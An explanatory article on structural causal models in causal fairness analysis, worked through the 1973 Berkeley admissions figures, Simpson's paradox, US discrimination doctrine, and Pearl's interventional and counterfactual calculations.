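# Structural causal models as a basis for causal fairness

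## What a causal analysis of discrimination tries to find out

Causal fairness analysis is a field of statistics and computer science that studies why outcomes such as admission, hiring or pay differ between groups of people. Researchers try to determine how much of a difference comes from decision-makers treating people differently because of their group, how much comes from other things that group membership affects, such as schooling or choice of occupation, and how much comes from factors that influence both group membership and the outcome. Many use structural causal models, a formalism developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl in which an equation for each variable describes what determines its value. A standard example is a set of university admissions figures from 1973.

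### The Berkeley admissions

For the fall quarter of 1973, the graduate division at the University of California, Berkeley decided on 12,763 applications to 101 departments and programmes. It admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and about 35% of the 4,321 women. People on campus had reason to suspect discrimination, because the university's *Report of the Subcommittee on the Status of Academic Women* (1970) had concluded that the university, consciously or not, discriminated against women in academic appointments.

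Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell analysed the university's admissions figures in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, published in *Science* in 1975. They used "bias" to mean an association between the decision and the applicant's sex that is too strong to attribute to chance, and "discrimination" to mean a decision that the applicant's sex influenced even though sex had no bearing on the qualifications for entry. The campus-wide figures clearly showed bias in this sense, since 277 fewer women were admitted than equal admission rates would have produced.

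Faculty in each department make most of the admissions decisions, so "Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions" looks for the departments responsible for the shortfall of women. Of the 85 departments where a comparison was possible, only four had a statistically significant shortfall of women, totaling 26, while six had a significant shortfall of men, totaling 64. The university-wide shortfall of 277 women largely disappears when departments are examined separately.

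The explanation was that the departments that attracted many women tended to be the ones that rejected most applicants. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English and 2% of the applicants to mechanical engineering. If every department had admitted women at its overall rate, about 1,433 women would have been admitted. The actual number was 1,493, a small but statistically significant excess. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data disappears or reverses within subgroups.

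Later writers usually quote a larger gap, of about 14 percentage points, and it comes from a smaller set of data. As R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley* records, the version that ships with the statistical language R covers only the six largest departments, which admitted 1,198 of 2,691 men (44.5%) and 557 of 1,835 women (30.4%). The campus-wide gap was just under 10 points. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, a textbook extract that shares its title with the original article, break the six departments down:

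| Department | Women's admission rate | Men's admission rate | Men's rate minus women's, in points | Women applying | Men applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 62% | −20 | 108 | 825 |
| B | 68% | 63% | −5 | 25 | 560 |
| C | 34% | 37% | +3 | 593 | 325 |
| D | 35% | 33% | −2 | 375 | 417 |
| E | 24% | 28% | +4 | 393 | 191 |
| F | 7% | 6% | −1 | 341 | 373 |

Departments A and B were by far the easiest to enter, and about half of the men applied to them, compared with 7% of the women. When Freedman and colleagues reweighted the admission rates as if both sexes had applied to the departments in the same proportions, the rate was 39% for men and 43% for women. Nearly all of the four-point advantage for women comes from department A. The differences in the other five departments almost cancel out, so the reweighted rates are better evidence against a large bias towards men than for a general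 preference for women.

Bickel and colleagues judged the admissions committees "quite fair on the whole" and attributed the gap to earlier stages of education. Schools had prepared girls less well in mathematics, and the departments that required less mathematics were more crowded. They thought that federal agencies, going by the campus-wide table alone, would have felt entitled to withhold research money from the university. But their verdict assumed that within each field the men and women who applied were equally qualified. They could not easily test this assumption, and they conceded that in its broadest form it was false.

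### Three routes to a gap

A pay gap between two groups can arise in three ways. An employer may pay a man more than a woman with an identical record because he is a man, which is the direct route. Gender can also affect pay through a mediator, such as years of full-time work. An employer may apply one pay scale to everyone, with higher pay for more years of such work, while women have fewer years because families and earlier employers expected them to look after children. Finally, a common cause can produce a gap even if group membership has no effect on pay. For example, the region where a family has lived for generations influences both a child's ethnicity and the wages that local employers pay, so two ethnic groups may differ in average pay even if no employer considers ethnicity. The literature calls this part of the gap spurious.

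A real disparity can combine direct, indirect and spurious effects. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2022) discuss COMPAS, a program that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict who would reoffend. It classified non-White people as high-risk 9 percentage points more often than White people. Race may have affected the prediction directly or through the number of earlier offences on a person's record, or the gap may reflect differences in age and sex between the racial groups in the data. In a tutorial of the same title, Bareinboim and Plecko (2022) divide the pay gap in US census data in the same way, with education and employment as mediators and age and nationality on the spurious route.

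The following terms describe the part that each variable plays:

- The protected attribute, X, is the characteristic whose role in the decision is at issue, such as race, gender or religion.
- The outcome, Y, is the decision or result under study, such as admission or salary.
- A mediator, W, is a variable that X affects and that in turn affects Y. In the Berkeley example the mediator is the applicant's choice of department, D.
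- A confounder, Z, is a common cause of X and Y, or a variable that carries the influence of such a cause to Y. X has no effect on it.
- A collider is a variable that two other variables both affect.

An analyst who holds a collider fixed can create an association where none existed. Suppose a college admits anyone who is either a strong student or a strong athlete. Even if the two talents are unrelated among applicants, the athletes at the college will have weaker grades on average than the other students, because applicants with neither talent are rejected. Department choice at Berkeley may be a collider as well as a mediator, since gender affects it and so may something the university did not record. If that unrecorded factor also affects admission, comparing men and women within one department no longer isolates the direct route. The statistician William Kruskal raised roughly this objection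 with Bickel.

### One gap, several processes

Plecko and Bareinboim use a deliberately simple model of the Berkeley admissions to show how little the gap reveals by itself. Each applicant chooses between the arts and humanities on one side and the sciences on the other. Women choose science with probability 0.5 and men with probability 0.5 + l, so l measures the effect of gender on department choice. A woman who applies in the arts gets in with probability 0.1. Being a man adds a to that probability, and applying to a science department adds b. The overall admission rates follow directly:

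- for men, 0.1 + a + (0.5 + l)·b
- for women, 0.1 + 0.5·b

Subtracting the second from the first leaves a gap of a + l·b. The term a is the direct part. The product l·b is the part that runs through department choice, and it is zero if gender has no effect on the choice or the choice has no effect on admission. The model contains no common cause of gender and admission, so there is no spurious part.

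Quite different values produce the same gap. The first row below has the values that Plecko and Bareinboim fit to the 14-point figure, and the other rows vary those values.

| a | l | b | Men's rate | Women's rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 59% | 45% | 14 points |
| 0.14 | 0 | 0.7 | 59% | 45% | 14 points |
| −0.04 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 54% | 40% | 14 points |
| −0.06 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 25% | 25% | 0 points |

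In the first row the committees ignore gender altogether and the whole gap comes from department choice. In the second, men and women choose alike and the committees favour men by 14 points in every department. The two rows agree even in the separate rates for men and women. The third row has committees that slightly favour women, behind a gap that seems to point the other way. The last row is perhaps the most awkward for anyone who would treat equal rates as proof of fairness, because there the committees penalise men and the difference in department choice hides it. (The model reproduces only the size of the Berkeley gap. The actual rates were 44.5% and 30.4%, well below those in the first row.)

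An analyst with data on department choice could tell the two cases apart, because 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science in the first row, whereas half of each do in the second. That inference is safe only if nothing unrecorded influences both department choice and admission, which the analyst cannot check from the admissions records. Sometimes even complete data on every measured variable is not enough. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) gives two causal graphs that generate the same joint distribution of the data but lead to different judgments about fairness. An analyst therefore has to make assumptions about how the data came about, and a causal model is a way to state them explicitly, so that others can dispute them.

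Suppose the first row is correct and the committees were blind to gender. Upbringing and schooling may still have shunted women towards crowded and poorly funded fields, as Bickel and colleagues thought. A causal analysis can show how large each part is, but whether that shunting counts as discrimination, and by whom, is a moral and legal question.

### Why the law raises causal questions

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 now contains both main doctrines of US employment discrimination law. One of them, disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court has read "because of" to mean but-for causation, so a court has to consider what the employer would have done if the same person had belonged to another group, which nobody can observe directly.

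Disparate impact concerns practices that are neutral on their face but fall more heavily on one group. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), for example, the employer required a high-school diploma and an intelligence test, although neither had much to do with job performance. A plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes the disparity, so a gap in the figures is not enough by itself. The employer can reply that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the plaintiff can still win by pointing to an equally effective alternative with less impact.

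Plecko and Bareinboim interpret the legal doctrines in terms of causal routes from the protected attribute to the outcome. On their reading, disparate treatment rules out the direct route, disparate impact in its extreme form rules out every route, and business necessity exempts certain mediators. A university that considered an applicant's gender would violate the disparate treatment doctrine, but one that admitted at different rates in different departments might have an acceptable justification.

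Federal enforcement of disparate impact has shrunk since 2025, though the doctrine remains in the statute. The UNC School of Government's *Anti-Discrimination Law Under the Second Trump Administration, Part 2* (2025) describes an executive order for agencies to give such cases low priority. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department has stopped treating unintentional disparities in schools as discrimination. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), Justice Department lawyers argued that the doctrine covers only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. They also want plaintiffs to prove that the practice itself, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices, caused the disparity. If courts adopt that view,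 fewer claims will succeed, and plaintiffs will need better causal evidence to win.

### Notation

Capital letters stand for variables and small letters for their values. In the Berkeley example x1 is a male applicant, x0 a female applicant, y admission and d a particular department. The conditional probability of y given x1 is the share of male applicants who gain admission:

P(y | x1) = P(y, x1) / P(x1)

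where P(y, x1) is the probability that an applicant is male and gets in. The gap is the difference P(y | x1) − P(y | x0), also known as the total variation or the parity gap. For the six largest departments it is 0.445 − 0.304, or about 0.14.

An overall rate is an average of departmental rates, weighted by where the members of the group apply:

P(y | x) = Σ_d P(y | x, d) · P(d | x)

Two groups can therefore differ overall because the rates P(y | x, d) differ, because the weights P(d | x) differ, or both.

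Gender X and admission Y are independent, written X ⊥ Y, if P(y | x) = P(y) for all values, so that knowing an applicant's gender doesn't help predict admission. They are conditionally independent given department D, written X ⊥ Y | D, if P(y | x, d) = P(y | d), so that gender doesn't help once the department is known. Bickel and colleagues invented two departments where gender and admission are dependent overall but independent given the department. Machismatics admits half of its 400 male and 200 female applicants, and social warfare admits a third of its 150 men and 450 women. Men and women are therefore admitted at the same rate within each department, but in total 250 of 550 men and 250 of 650 women get in, so P(y | x1) is about 0.45 and P(y | x0) about 0.38. Conditioning on a collider does the reverse and makes independent variables dependent. In the college that takes strong students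 and strong athletes, academic and athletic talent are independent among applicants but dependent among those admitted.

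## Pearl's definition of a structural causal model

In a structural causal model, a separate rule produces each variable in the data from other variables and from background factors that usually nobody has recorded. Pearl set out the standard definition in his book *Causality* (2000). Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, present it as a list of four parts, ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩:

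- U is the set of exogenous variables. Factors outside the model determine their values.
- V is the set of endogenous variables, V1 to Vn, whose values the model itself determines. In the Berkeley example they are gender, department and admission.
- F is a set of functions, one for each endogenous variable. The function f_i computes V_i from some of the other endogenous variables, called the parents of V_i, and from some of the exogenous ones: v_i ← f_i(pa_i, u_i).
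- P(U) is a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. It describes how common each combination of background factors is in the population.

The simple admissions model of Plecko and Bareinboim, with the values that match the 14-point gap, has three endogenous variables and one exogenous variable for each. X is 1 for a man, D is 1 for a science department and Y is 1 for admission. The functions are:

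- X ← 1 if U_X < 0.5, otherwise 0
- D ← 1 if U_D < 0.5 + 0.2X, otherwise 0
- Y ← 1 if U_Y < 0.1 + 0.7D, otherwise 0

Under P(U), the three noise terms are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so each has probability t of falling below a threshold t. The thresholds are therefore the probabilities of the earlier model. X does not appear in the equation for Y because the committees in this version ignore gender. Each function gives only one result for given values of the parents and the noise, so all the randomness in the model comes from P(U).

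### Why the equations run in one direction

The arrow ← marks an assignment, in which the right-hand side determines the left-hand side but the left does not determine the right. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, gives the example of a disease of severity x and a symptom of severity y, where y = βx + u_Y and u_Y stands for everything else that affects the symptom. Algebraically, this is equivalent to x = (y − u_Y)/β, and the same numbers satisfy both equations. Read as assignments, however, they predict different effects of treatment. Suppose β is 2 and a patient has x = 3 and u_Y = 1, so the symptom has severity 7. A painkiller that reduces the symptom to 1 leaves the disease at 3, but the rearranged equation implies that the disease would drop to (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Reversing a pay equation in the same way would imply that giving employees a raise increases their work experience.

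The form of an equation does not show whether it is structural. *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks* (2013) treats "structural" as a semantic notion with no formal test, because it depends on the mechanism that the equation describes. For example, an analyst who regresses admission on gender and department gets an equation of the right form, but still has to argue that it describes how committees decide.

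Pearl calls a system of equations structural only if each equation is autonomous, meaning that it stays the same when someone changes the others. If a recruitment drive led women to choose science as often as men, the equation for D would change. Autonomy requires the equation for Y to stay the same, with arts departments still admitting 10% of their applicants and science departments 80%. Predicting a policy's effect by replacing one equation assumes that the others don't change.

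Autonomy can fail when, for example, a medical treatment changes how patients behave or how doctors measure the outcome, as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) mention in *Causal Inference*. Limited places are a more obvious problem in university admissions. In the model, 60 of every 100 applicants choose science, and science departments admit 48 of them. After the recruitment drive, 70 would choose science. If there were still only 48 places, the admission rate in science would fall from 80% to about 69%, so the equation for Y would change.

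The economist Robert Lucas raised a similar objection in 1976 to the large economic models of his day, whose equations shifted when governments changed policy. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, replies that if a policy has side effects, the analyst should include them in the model and ask about the effect of the whole policy. For admissions, this would mean adding the numbers of applicants and places as variables. The reply seems right to the extent that the side effects are known, but an analyst who has overlooked one will be confident in a wrong answer.

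### One unit, one outcome

A model is acyclic if its variables can stand in an order in which every equation uses only variables that come earlier. In the admissions model the order is X, D, Y. An analyst who knows all three noise values can then work down the list: U_X gives the applicant's gender, gender and U_D give the department, and the department and U_Y give the decision. One full setting u of the exogenous variables, called a unit, therefore fixes every endogenous variable. Three examples:

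| U_X | U_D | U_Y | Gender | Department | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | man | science, since 0.6 < 0.7 | admission, since 0.5 < 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | woman | arts, since 0.6 > 0.5 | rejection, since 0.5 > 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | woman | science, since 0.4 < 0.5 | admission, since 0.5 < 0.8 |

The man in the top row and the woman below him have the same U_D and U_Y, but only he gets in, even though the committees ignore gender. The difference comes entirely from the threshold for choosing science.

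Pearl points out that two people with the same noise values are the same unit in the model. A unit is therefore closer to a type of person than to an individual, and how specific the types are depends on what the analyst includes in U.

If a model has a cycle, a unit may not determine the values of its variables. Forré and Mooij (2025), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Causality*, give an example that reduces to two equations, X1 ← X2 and X2 ← X1 + c, where c is set outside the model. If c is 0, any two equal numbers are a solution. If c is 1, there is no solution. Other coefficients can give a single solution, and Forré and Mooij develop a theory for well-behaved cyclic models. Bareinboim and colleagues assume acyclic models throughout, but an analyst can often remove a feedback loop by indexing the variables by time. For example, a low credit score can raise a borrower's interest rate,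 and the higher payments can lead to a default that lowers the score further. With time-indexed variables, this year's score affects next year's score rather than itself.

### From equations to admission rates

The observational distribution is the distribution of the endogenous variables when nobody interferes with the system, and it is what ordinary data are a sample of. It follows from the model by simple bookkeeping. To find the probability of some combination of values v, take all the units that produce it and add up their probabilities:

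P(v) = Σ P(u), over all u for which V(u) = v

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with two dice, U1 and U2, and a model whose endogenous variables are their sum, X, and their difference, Y. Each of the 36 possible throws has probability 1/36. Six of them have a difference of zero, so P(Y = 0) is 1/6. Only a double one gives a sum of 2, and its difference is zero, so P(Y = 0 | X = 2) is 1. The sum and the difference are therefore associated even though neither appears in the equation for the other.

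In the admissions model the noise terms are continuous, so volumes take the place of sums. A unit is a point in a cube with sides of length 1, and the probability of an event is the volume of the region where it happens. Men who get into science departments, for example, occupy the box where U_X < 0.5, U_D < 0.7 and U_Y < 0.8, with volume 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28. The same calculation for each group gives:

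| Group | Share of all applicants | Chance of admission | Successful applicants as a share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, science | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.280 |
| Men, arts | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.015 |
| Women, science | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.200 |
| Women, arts | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 |

Men who get in make up 0.280 + 0.015 = 0.295 of all applicants, and women who get in make up 0.200 + 0.025 = 0.225. Each gender is half of the population, so the admission rates are:

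- P(y | x1) = 0.295 / 0.5 = 0.59
- P(y | x0) = 0.225 / 0.5 = 0.45

The gap is 0.14. (Readers who check this against Plecko and Bareinboim's own derivation will find a line with 1 where it should have 0.1. Their final formula is correct.)

### What the noise stands for

Plecko and Bareinboim describe U_D as the applicant's natural inclination towards science and U_Y as the impression the applicant made in an interview. The mathematics doesn't require these descriptions. U_D covers everything apart from gender that affects the choice of department, which could include a good physics teacher or a parent who is an engineer. The label matters when people judge the result, because nobody is to blame for a natural inclination, but a school may be to blame for having no physics teacher.

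On one view, noise consists of causes that the analyst has left out. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of weather delays, which a modeller might treat as noise because the influence of weather is hard to model precisely. Someone with better information could move the weather from U to V and give it its own equation. On another view, some noise is real chance. If a department draws lots for its last place, no further facts about the applicants will predict who gets it. Wang and colleagues allow for both readings, and the observational distribution is the same under either. The choice matters when an analyst asks what would have happened to a particular applicant in other circumstances, since the answer depends on keeping that applicant's noise fixed. It is easy to see what this means for test scores, but much less clear what it means for the result of a lottery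 that never took place.

The way noise enters an equation is also an assumption, and data on the endogenous variables may not be enough to test it. In the admissions model, a lower U_Y is always better. The 10% of applicants below 0.1 would get in anywhere, the 70% between 0.1 and 0.8 would get in only in science, and the rest would get in nowhere. If science departments instead admitted everyone whose U_Y is above 0.2, they would still admit 80%, and every number in the table of groups would stay the same. But the applicants below 0.1 would now get in only in the arts. The two models fit all the admissions data equally well, but they differ on which departments would admit a given applicant.

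Noise in a structural equation differs from the residual in a regression, which is the part of the outcome that the fitted equation leaves over. As Pearl stresses, a residual is uncorrelated with the explanatory variables by construction, whereas noise consists of real factors that may be related to anything. If applicants who are good at mathematics tend to choose science and also tend to impress committees, then U_D and U_Y are dependent. An ordinary least-squares regression of admission on department will still produce residuals that are uncorrelated with department, so examining the residuals won't reveal the dependence.

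The definition above does not require the noise terms to be independent, and authors differ on whether it should. Wang and colleagues point out that Definition 7.1.1 in Pearl's book leaves the noise unrestricted, while Definition 2.2.2 requires independence. They therefore avoid the term "structural causal model" and use separate names for the two versions. Forré and Mooij require independence but let one noise variable enter several equations, so their models can still contain hidden common causes. The admissions model satisfies all of these definitions. For real data the difference is substantial, because readers can't tell from the term "structural causal model" alone whether the author has ruled out hidden common causes.

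### Three meanings of "exogenous"

Pearl calls a variable exogenous if factors outside the model determine it. Econometricians usually call an explanatory variable exogenous if it is uncorrelated with the error term of the equation in which it appears. They call a correlation between the two "endogeneity", and it biases the usual regression estimate of the variable's effect. Others use "exogenous" for variables that have no parents in the diagram. For instance, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) models a gas grill in which the knob's position and the pressing of the igniter are exogenous, since no equation determines them, while the flame is endogenous.

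In the admissions model the three meanings give different answers:

| Meaning of "exogenous" | Gender, X | Department, D |
|---|---|---|
| Determined outside the model (Pearl) | no | no |
| Uncorrelated with the noise in the equation for admission (econometrics) | yes | yes |
| Without parents in the diagram | yes | no |

A protected attribute X often has no parents, but it is still endogenous in Pearl's sense because it has an equation, such as X ← 1 if U_X < 0.5. Only the noise U_X comes from outside the model. Giving X its own noise allows an analyst to ask whether that noise is related to the noise in other equations. If a model of the ethnic pay gap leaves out region, the common cause in the earlier example, ethnicity has no parents, yet its noise and the noise in the pay equation are dependent. The spurious part of the pay gap comes from that dependence, and an analyst who takes ethnicity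 as given could easily miss it. In the COMPAS example, Plecko and Bareinboim allow for the same kind of dependence by letting the noise for race share information with the noise for age and sex.

Pearl's distinction also depends on which variables the analyst chooses to explain within the model. A study of one university might treat the quality of an applicant's school as part of the noise, while a study of the whole education system would give it an equation.

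### The causal diagram and its missing arrows

Few analysts know the equations behind their data. They usually know, or are willing to assume, only which variables could affect which others. A causal diagram records this knowledge or these assumptions. It has a node for each endogenous variable and an arrow from V_i to V_j whenever V_i appears in the equation for V_j. A two-headed arrow between two variables shows that their noise terms are shared or dependent.

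The admissions equations give the diagram X → D → Y. An analyst who had not seen the equations could hardly rule out that committees consider gender, and would add an arrow X → Y. This larger diagram is also compatible with the model, because an arrow allows for an influence but does not require one. It is compatible with very different models too. Plecko and Bareinboim give the example of a rule that admits an applicant if U_Y < 0.1 + βXD. With β = 0.7, science departments would admit 80% of men and 10% of women, but the larger diagram would be the same as for committees that ignore gender.

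A missing arrow is a much stronger statement, since it rules out a direct influence. The diagram with all three arrows rests on six such assumptions: department does not affect gender, admission affects neither gender nor department, and the noise terms of the three variables are pairwise independent. Removing X → Y adds a seventh, that committees ignore gender.

Pearl observes that none of the seven assumptions can be tested by itself, but that together they have a testable consequence. If X → D → Y is the complete diagram, gender and admission must be independent within each department. The Berkeley figures contradict this, because department A admitted women at a much higher rate than men, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. So at least one of the assumptions is wrong for Berkeley, but the figures don't show which. The committee in department A may have favoured women,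 or something unrecorded may have influenced both where people applied and whether they got in. Putting X → Y back into the diagram removes the conflict, but only because no table of gender, department and admission could contradict the new diagram.

Collecting more data of the same kind does not show whether a causal assumption is correct. Pearl compares causal assumptions with a Bayesian statistician's prior probabilities. A poor prior tends to matter less as the sample grows, but a wrong causal assumption can lead to as large an error with a million applicants as with a hundred.

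### From Wright to Pearl

The geneticist Sewall Wright began to combine equations with diagrams in the 1920s. He wrote linear equations like the one for the disease and the symptom, and added arrows because the equations alone did not show which variable was the cause. He also found rules for reading correlations off the diagram. With variables rescaled to variance 1, the correlation between disease and symptom is β + Cov(U_X, U_Y), so it equals the effect β only if the noise terms are uncorrelated.

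The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo asked in 1943 what an equation such as y = ax + ε1 means when a second equation, x = by + ε2, holds at the same time. Because y also affects x, the term ax is not the average value of y among cases where x has a given value. Haavelmo answered that the coefficient a describes an experiment in which somebody sets x and observes y. He imagined a government that holds national income at a chosen level by adjusting its own spending, and worked out the consequences by changing the equation for income but not those for consumption and investment. In 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold simplified the procedure by deleting the equation for the controlled variable, a step they called "wiping out".

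This reading of the equations gained acceptance slowly. In 1992 the economist Arthur Goldberger and the statistician Nanny Wermuth were still arguing about whether a coefficient like *a* has more than a statistical meaning, and both quoted Haavelmo in support. In *Regression and Causation*, Chen and Pearl (2013) examined six leading econometrics textbooks and found positions ranging from complete denial to partial acceptance of the equations' causal content.

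Pearl credits part of his approach to a lecture Peter Spirtes gave in Uppsala in 1991, where a slide showed how a causal diagram changes when someone manipulates a variable. Pearl combined this idea with deterministic equations that include noise. Wright and Haavelmo had used linear equations, in which an effect is a coefficient. In Pearl's version, the functions can take any form, and an effect is the change in the solution when a constant replaces one of the equations.

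## How the equations yield interventional and counterfactual quantities

An analyst can use the equations of a structural causal model to work out what would happen under an intervention, by changing one equation and solving the system again. The intervention do(x) replaces the function for a variable X with a constant x. Bareinboim and colleagues call the resulting model a submodel, written M_x. It keeps the original model M's exogenous variables, their distribution P(U) and all the other functions.

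Suppose the university sent every applicant to a science department, which in the admissions model is the intervention do(D = 1). The equation for D becomes D ← 1, and those for X and Y stay the same. The committees now admit 80% of all applicants, up from 52%. When applicants choose their own department, 58% of those applying to science are men, so applying to science is weak evidence that an applicant is a man. Under the intervention the share is 50%, and applying to science is no evidence of gender because gender no longer affects the department. The contrast is starker in Bareinboim and colleagues' example of two dice. Seeing that the dice sum to 2 makes it certain that their difference is zero, but if a player announces "2" whatever the dice show, the probability of a zero difference stays at 1/6.

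The potential response Y_x(u) is the value that Y takes for unit u in the submodel M_x. For example, an applicant with U_D = 0.6 and U_Y = 0.5 gets in as a man but not as a woman, so Y_x1(u) = 1 and Y_x0(u) = 0. One of the two responses is always the actual outcome. If the applicant is a woman, Y_x0(u) is the decision she received. Statisticians in the tradition of Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin start from potential responses without defining them, whereas Pearl derives them from the equations.

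The interventional distribution comes from the same bookkeeping as the observational one, applied to the submodel:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(u), over all u for which Y_x(u) = y

In the admissions model, P(y | do(x1)) is 0.59 and P(y | do(x0)) is 0.45, the same as the observed rates for men and women. The interventional and observed rates match because gender has no parents in this model and its noise is independent of all the other noise. Without that independence, the observed difference can even have the opposite sign from the interventional one. Whether anyone could set a person's gender, even in principle, is a separate dispute.

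### A drug that seems to help

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with an invented disease. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to it. Only resistant patients have hypertension, and 95% of them do. Doctors give a drug to 90% of the patients with hypertension and to 10% of the others. Resistant patients always survive if they take the drug, and 70% of them survive without it. Patients without resistance always die if they take the drug, and 30% of them survive without it.

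| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients | 29% | 71% |
| Resistant patients in the group | 74% | 5% |
| Survivors in the group | 74% | 32% |

To four decimals the survival rates are 0.7414 and 0.3197, so patients who take the drug survive more often by about 0.42. (Bareinboim and colleagues print 0.43, but their own rates give 0.42.) Now suppose a health official orders the drug for everyone. The constant 1 replaces the doctors' equation, and only the resistant quarter survives:

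- P(survival | do(drug)) = 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25
- P(survival | do(no drug)) = 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.40

The effect of the intervention is −0.15. The drug looks good in the records because doctors mostly give it to people who were likely to survive anyway. Still, the doctors are not making a mistake, because 44% of patients survive under their choices, more than if everyone or no one received the drug.

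A pay gap can mislead in the same way. An ethnic group that lives mainly in a high-wage region may earn more on average than other groups, even though employers in every region pay its members less than other workers there.

### Three steps to a counterfactual

An intervention concerns a whole population, but a complaint of discrimination usually concerns one person, and part of what happened to her is already known. Would this woman, whom the university rejected, have got in as a man? The question combines a fact (she is a woman and didn't get in) with a supposition that contradicts it. The calculation has three steps:

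1. Abduction: use the facts of the case to update the distribution of the noise.
2. Action: replace the equation for X by the constant x.
3. Prediction: solve the changed equations with the updated noise.

Pearl works through a linear case, y = 2x + u_Y, which fits the earlier example if x is the severity of the disease and y the severity of its symptom. A patient has a disease of severity 3 and a symptom of severity 7. To find out how severe the symptom would have been with a disease of severity 1, the analyst first infers that u_Y is 7 − 2 × 3 = 1. Setting x to 1 and keeping the same u_Y gives a symptom of severity 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

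In the admissions model, an applicant's observed values narrow the noise to a range rather than a single value. One example is a woman who applied in the arts and was rejected (X = 0, D = 0, Y = 0).

- Abduction: she chose the arts, so her U_D is at least 0.5. The arts department turned her down, so her U_Y is at least 0.1. Within these ranges both terms are still uniform and independent.
- Action: X becomes 1, which raises the threshold for choosing science from 0.5 to 0.7.
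- Prediction: she would now choose science if her U_D is below 0.7, which has probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Science would admit her if her U_Y is below 0.8, which has probability 0.7/0.9. If she still chose the arts, she would fail again.

The probability that she would have got in as a man is therefore 0.4 × 0.7/0.9 = 0.311. For a woman rejected by a science department, this probability is 0. Her U_D is below 0.5, so she would have chosen science as a man too, and her U_Y is at least 0.8, which is too high to get in there.

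Out of every 1,000 women, arts departments reject 450 and science departments reject 100. About 140 of these 550, or 25.5%, would have got in if they had been men. The committees in this model ignore gender, so all 140 would have got in because they would have applied to a different department.

### Why the noise stays fixed

Only 25.5% of rejected women would have been admitted as men, although 59% of men in general are admitted. The first figure is lower because of abduction, the step that uses a woman's rejection as evidence about her noise. The calculation then keeps that noise in the hypothetical case where she is a man. Drawing new noise instead would give the 59% rate for a randomly chosen man.

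Only the noise can identify the same applicant in both cases, because the equations are the same for everyone and the applicant's gender, department and result may all differ. Pearl writes that a unit's name or identity doesn't matter, only the background conditions that determine how it responds. Wang and colleagues give an example in which keeping the noise fixed changes the answer. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. On average, guessing tails is no better than guessing heads. But given that you guessed heads and lost, guessing tails would have won, because the coin would have landed the same way.

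A counterfactual holds fixed whatever the analyst counts as noise. Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, includes everything that might affect a person's reaction, before and after the treatment. If U_Y includes the interviewer's mood, that mood stays the same in the counterfactual where the woman in the example is a man.

The answer also depends on how the noise enters the equations. If science departments instead admit everyone whose U_Y is above 0.2, all the admission rates stay the same, but the probability that the woman whom the arts department rejected would have got in as a man rises from 0.311 to 0.4 × 0.8/0.9 = 0.356.

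### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three layers, which he associates with seeing, doing and imagining. Bareinboim and colleagues named the arrangement the Pearl Causal Hierarchy. In the admissions model, typical questions are:

| Layer | Activity | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, associational | Seeing | What share of male applicants get in? | 59% |
| 2, interventional | Doing | What share of applicants would get in if everyone had to apply to science? | 80% |
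| 3, counterfactual | Imagining | What share of the rejected women would have got in as men? | 25.5% |

A layer-3 quantity can involve several submodels at once. Its probability is the total probability of the units that give the required result in each of them:

P(y_x, …, z_w) = Σ P(u), over all u for which Y_x(u) = y, …, Z_w(u) = z

Plecko and Bareinboim calculate the probability that an applicant would be admitted both as a man and as a woman, which is 0.45 with the values used here. The same notation covers nested counterfactuals, in which a mediator takes the value it would have had under a different setting of X.

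Each layer includes the one below it, because observing is the same as intervening on nothing, and an interventional probability is a counterfactual probability that involves a single submodel. The but-for test in employment law belongs to layer 3, since it concerns a case whose actual outcome the court already knows.

### Equal rates with different counterfactuals

Two models can give the same results for interventions but different answers about what would have happened to a particular individual. In a simplified example that ignores department, admission depends only on gender and a noise term U, uniform between 0 and 1. In both models, a woman is admitted if U is below 0.45. A man is admitted if U is below 0.59 in the first model and if U is above 0.41 in the second.

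| Applicants who would get in | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| as a man and as a woman | 45% | 4% |
| only as a man | 14% | 55% |
| only as a woman | 0% | 41% |
| as neither | 41% | 0% |

Both models have an admission rate of 59% for men and 45% for women, whether one observes gender or sets it. But in the first model, 0.14/0.55 = 25.5% of the rejected women would have been admitted had they been men, while in the second all of them would have been. Changing an applicant's gender would change the outcome for 14% of applicants in the first model and 96% in the second.

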